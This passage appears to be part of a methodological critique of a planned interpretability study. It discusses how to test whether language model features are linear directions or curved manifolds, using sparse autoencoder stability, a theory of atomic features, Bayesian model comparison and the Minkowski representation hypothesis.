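The plan lists expected scores with error margins, such as 15 ± 5 latents per manifold and 25% ± 5% dead latents for a standard autoencoder. These scores are guesses, and the plan's earlier table gives different ones, "5+" latents per manifold and about 20% dead latents. Using such guesses as thresholds would build the author's expectations into the test.

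### Choosing the statistics in advance

Statistics that researchers use to tune the generators cannot also serve as evidence. A fair design would assign each one a role before anyone looks at the language model's results:

| Role | Statistics |
|---|---|
| Tuning the generators | lengths, covariance, firing rates of latents, explained variance at one L0 |
| Checking the fit | explained variance at other values of L0, share of dead latents, error at other dictionary sizes |
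| Testing the hypotheses | agreement between training runs, cosines between neighbouring latents as the dictionary grows, whether latents exclude each other more with distance, whether their strengths obey a fixed relation |

The checks show whether a generator resembles the language model in properties it was not tuned to match. The tests are measurements for which the two hypotheses predict different results. Explained variance can be high under either hypothesis, so it is not one of the tests.

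To set the thresholds, the researcher could produce 100 models from each generator, with settings drawn at random from plausible ranges, and record how often each test gives a positive result. The researcher would then apply the tests to the language model with the same thresholds. Tests based on interventions need networks trained on the generated data.

### Agreement between training runs

Comparing autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point, or seed, is an attractive test because it needs no labels. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of latents were shared between seeds in an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. But the training setup has a large influence on agreement:

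- **Design.** Paulo and Belrose found that TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than those with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, under 1% of the latents were unstable with an L1 penalty, compared with 5% to 12% for TopK.
- **Active latents.** In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of latents were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256.
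- **Training data.** Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B. By a strict criterion, 2% of latents matched after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to that of the reference at 5 million.

A researcher therefore cannot tell which hypothesis an agreement of 30% favours without knowing what agreement each generator produces under the same training conditions.

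Measuring how disagreement between autoencoders changes with more data may be more useful than measuring it once. Ghosh and colleagues prove that autoencoders trained on different amounts of data converge to the same latents under four conditions. One condition is that all the best solutions have the same latents. A circle violates it because its latents can rotate within the plane. Disagreement about a circle should therefore persist however much data the autoencoders receive, while disagreement about straight features should shrink if the dictionary is large enough and training finds the best solution.

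In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup, the share of unstable latents fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Persistent rotation could explain this, but so could a dictionary that is too small or training that gets stuck.

The usual matching rule counts two latents as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows angles of up to about 46°, so it can miss this rotation entirely. If each run has n latents evenly spaced around the same circle, every latent is within 180°/n of one in the other run. With four or more latents, that is at most 45°, so every latent has a match regardless of the rotation. A circle can look unstable under this rule only if the runs cover it unevenly, use very few latents, or have latents that point partly out of its plane.

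A more sensitive measure would be the ratio of the angle between matching latents in different runs to the angle between neighbouring latents in the same run. On an evenly tiled circle, this ratio averages a quarter, however many latents there are. With 12 latents, for example, the average angles are 7.5° and 30°. For well-recovered straight features, the ratio should approach zero with more training, because matching latents converge while neighbours stay far apart. Poorly recovered straight features could also give a ratio of a quarter, and the linear generator would show how often this happens.

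*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* also reports that six statistics from a single run can predict which latents are stable. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the prediction ranks the stable one higher about 87% of the time. Crowding by neighbouring latents predicts stability nearly as well on its own. Either hypothesis could explain the link between crowding and stability, because latents that tile a curve crowd each other, and so do latents that mix related straight features. A matched comparison would show whether the link is stronger for curves.

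### A theory of atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) instead derives predictions from the linear hypothesis itself. It assumes that every activation is a sum of at most K active features out of a much larger number M. It also assumes that the features' directions are spread out enough for the activation to determine which features are active and how strongly. It calls these features atomic.

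Their uniqueness theorem applies when the inputs include enough combinations of features. Any other dictionary that describes every activation exactly with fewer total features then needs at least 2K active features on some inputs. They illustrate this with someone who always sees trees next to sidewalks and coins one word for the pair. To describe a tree by itself, that person needs a second word that means "no sidewalk", so the combined word saves nothing.

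A second theorem, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries with fewer latents than there are features. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, with the most common features first. A nearly optimal dictionary with m latents recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C · (pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. A feature must therefore be common compared with everything that the dictionary has no room for. This guarantee is weak. If pᵢ falls like 1/i², the guaranteed number of recovered features grows only like √m, so a dictionary 16 times as large is sure to recover only four times as many. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, autoencoders recovered a much larger share.

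They tested three predictions on two text-embedding models, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents:

- **Common features should persist in larger dictionaries.** About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one.
- **Dictionaries trained on different texts should share features.** They had 26–59% of their directions in common. For principal components, which also depend on the texts, the figure was at most 15%.
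- **General features that split should return in larger dictionaries.** A latent for words beginning with "a" gave way to latents for "ab", "ap" and so on in medium-sized dictionaries, and then reappeared in the largest. The effect vanished when the medium-sized dictionaries could use as many active latents as the largest, which suggests that too strict a sparsity limit caused the splitting.

These results show that instability is not universal, but they don't rule out manifolds. Two latents again needed a cosine similarity of only 0.7 to count as a match, so latents that tile a circle in a small dictionary would also have matches in every larger one.

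Two of the other results are more direct evidence against fine tiling. Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison across texts, counting only pairs in which neither direction had another candidate above the threshold. A circle tiled by eight or more evenly spaced latents would contribute no such pairs, because each latent would have at least two candidates. The range barely changed, from 26–59% to 25–57%, so such circles can explain only a few of the matches. In the second result, the typical cosine between latents for different "a" prefixes fell from 0.144 with 32,000 latents to 0.008 with 131,000, whereas tiling would make neighbours more similar as the dictionary grows. But letter prefixes form a hierarchy rather than a continuous quantity, so few people would expect them to lie on a curve.

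Peng and colleagues suggest that curved shapes are consistent with their theory, because atomic features with correlated strengths can produce them even when the features' directions are unrelated. They show that small sets of features reproduce the shapes formed by dates and colours. Any curve can be reproduced this way, just as a circle can be built from a cosine and a sine. Researchers would have to run the same tests on a matched manifold generator to find out whether the three predictions favour atomic features.

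### How much a result should count

Bayes' rule gives the weight of a positive test result:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(positive | manifold) / P(positive | linear),

where the odds are those of the manifold hypothesis against the linear one. The two probabilities come from the generated models. All the figures in this part are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Suppose a test is positive for 90% of manifold models and 30% of linear ones. A positive result on the language model then multiplies the odds in favor of the manifold hypothesis by 3. If the two hypotheses were equally likely before, the manifold hypothesis now has a probability of 75%. Suppose also that many of the linear models that tested positive had unrealistic correlations, and that matching the generated models more closely to the language model reduces the linear rate from 30% to 5%. The same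 result now multiplies the odds by 18, for a probability of about 95%. If matching instead adds realistic hierarchies that raise the linear rate to 60%, the result multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

A small simulation also leaves the factor uncertain. If 5 out of 100 linear models test positive, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1.6% and 11%, so the factor could be between about 8 and 55. Researchers can multiply the factors from several tests only if the tests are independent. Two independent tests with a factor of 3 each give a combined factor of 9, but if the second test is positive whenever the first is, its positive result adds nothing.

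Comparing the generators by their best fits would be unfair. The manifold generator can vary the number and types of its shapes, and with no curves it becomes the linear generator, so its best fit can never be worse than the linear generator's. Bayes' rule instead uses a probability averaged over all the settings that the researcher considered plausible beforehand, which penalizes a generator with more freedom.

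For example, suppose we divide the possible values of a statistic into ten ranges. The linear generator produces models with values in one range 55% of the time and in each of the others 5% of the time, while the manifold generator produces models with values in each range 10% of the time. If the language model's value is in the 55% range, the odds shift by a factor of 5.5 towards the linear hypothesis. This is true even though some manifold models match the result perfectly, because the manifold generator produces models that match every other result just as often. If the language model's value is in any other range, the odds shift by a factor of 2 towards the manifold hypothesis.

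The penalty also applies to linear models that imitate curves. Seven random directions in hundreds of dimensions would almost never lie in one plane in calendar order. A linear generator that arranges them this way needs an extra assumption, unless correlations in the data would lead a network to the same arrangement anyway.

### Ways the comparison can fail

The size of the penalty depends on the range of values the researcher allows for each parameter. If the share of curved features can be anything from 0% to 100%, the manifold generator spreads its predictions widely. If the researcher knows from a pilot study that 3% works well and allows only values near 3%, the penalty almost disappears. Researchers should fix the ranges in advance, then repeat the calculation with different ranges. If a reasonable change of range reverses the result, the test is inconclusive.

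Bayes' rule can favor one hypothesis even when both generators are wrong. If a result occurs in 1% of manifold models and 0.1% of linear ones, it multiplies the odds in favor of the manifold hypothesis by 10, even though it is rare under both. Real networks may contain structure that neither generator includes, such as the onion codes that Csordás and colleagues found in recurrent networks. If the language model falls far outside the range of both generators on the held-out checks, the researcher should improve the generators before interpreting the odds.

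Fel, Wang and colleagues developed one possible alternative, the Minkowski representation hypothesis, in *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025). It starts from a large set of points in activation space, called archetypes, which belong to separate groups. An activation is

x = p₁ + p₂ + … , with one point pᵢ for each active group.

Each pᵢ is a weighted average of the archetypes in its group, with weights that are never negative and add up to one, so its possible values fill a polytope with archetypes at its corners. For an image patch showing a rabbit, one group might contribute a mixture of animal types, another the position in the image, and a third the distance from the camera. The Minkowski sum of several shapes is the set of all points you can get by adding one point from each shape.

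The motivation comes from attention, where each head computes a weighted average of vectors, one for each token. The weights are positive and add up to one, so the head's output lies in the convex hull of these vectors, which is a polytope. For example, if a head gives the vectors (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) the weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, its output is (1, 1). The layer then adds up the outputs of its heads, so the result lies in the Minkowski sum of their polytopes. However, the network computes new vectors for every input, so the argument doesn't show that all inputs share one set of archetypes.

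The evidence comes from DINOv2, an image model, and the researchers call it preliminary. Using only about 10 archetypes per image, they reconstructed the activations at least as well as a sparse autoencoder. But archetypes specific to one image have an advantage over a dictionary that has to work for all images. Straight lines between activations also quickly left the region that normal activations occupy, but this would also happen under many other geometries.

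If this hypothesis were true of a language model, a comparison with only two generators could wrongly favour manifolds. The weights in a group always add up to one, so latents for its archetypes would constrain each other's strengths, much as they do on a curve. Straight paths could distinguish the two cases, because a straight path between two archetypes in the same group passes only through valid mixtures, while one across a circle leaves the circle. The best safeguard is a third generator that draws random weights for the archetypes in each active group and is matched in the same way as the others.

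Even this may not identify the features. *Into the Rabbit Hull* points out that different sets of shapes can usually produce the same Minkowski sum. A regular hexagon is the sum of three line segments, but also of two triangles, one upside down. The segments could be three straight features with limited strengths, and the triangles could be two groups of three archetypes. The hexagon's outline cannot distinguish the two, though how densely the activations fill it might. The researchers suggest also using the attention weights and the activations of earlier layers, which contain information about the separate parts before the network adds them together.
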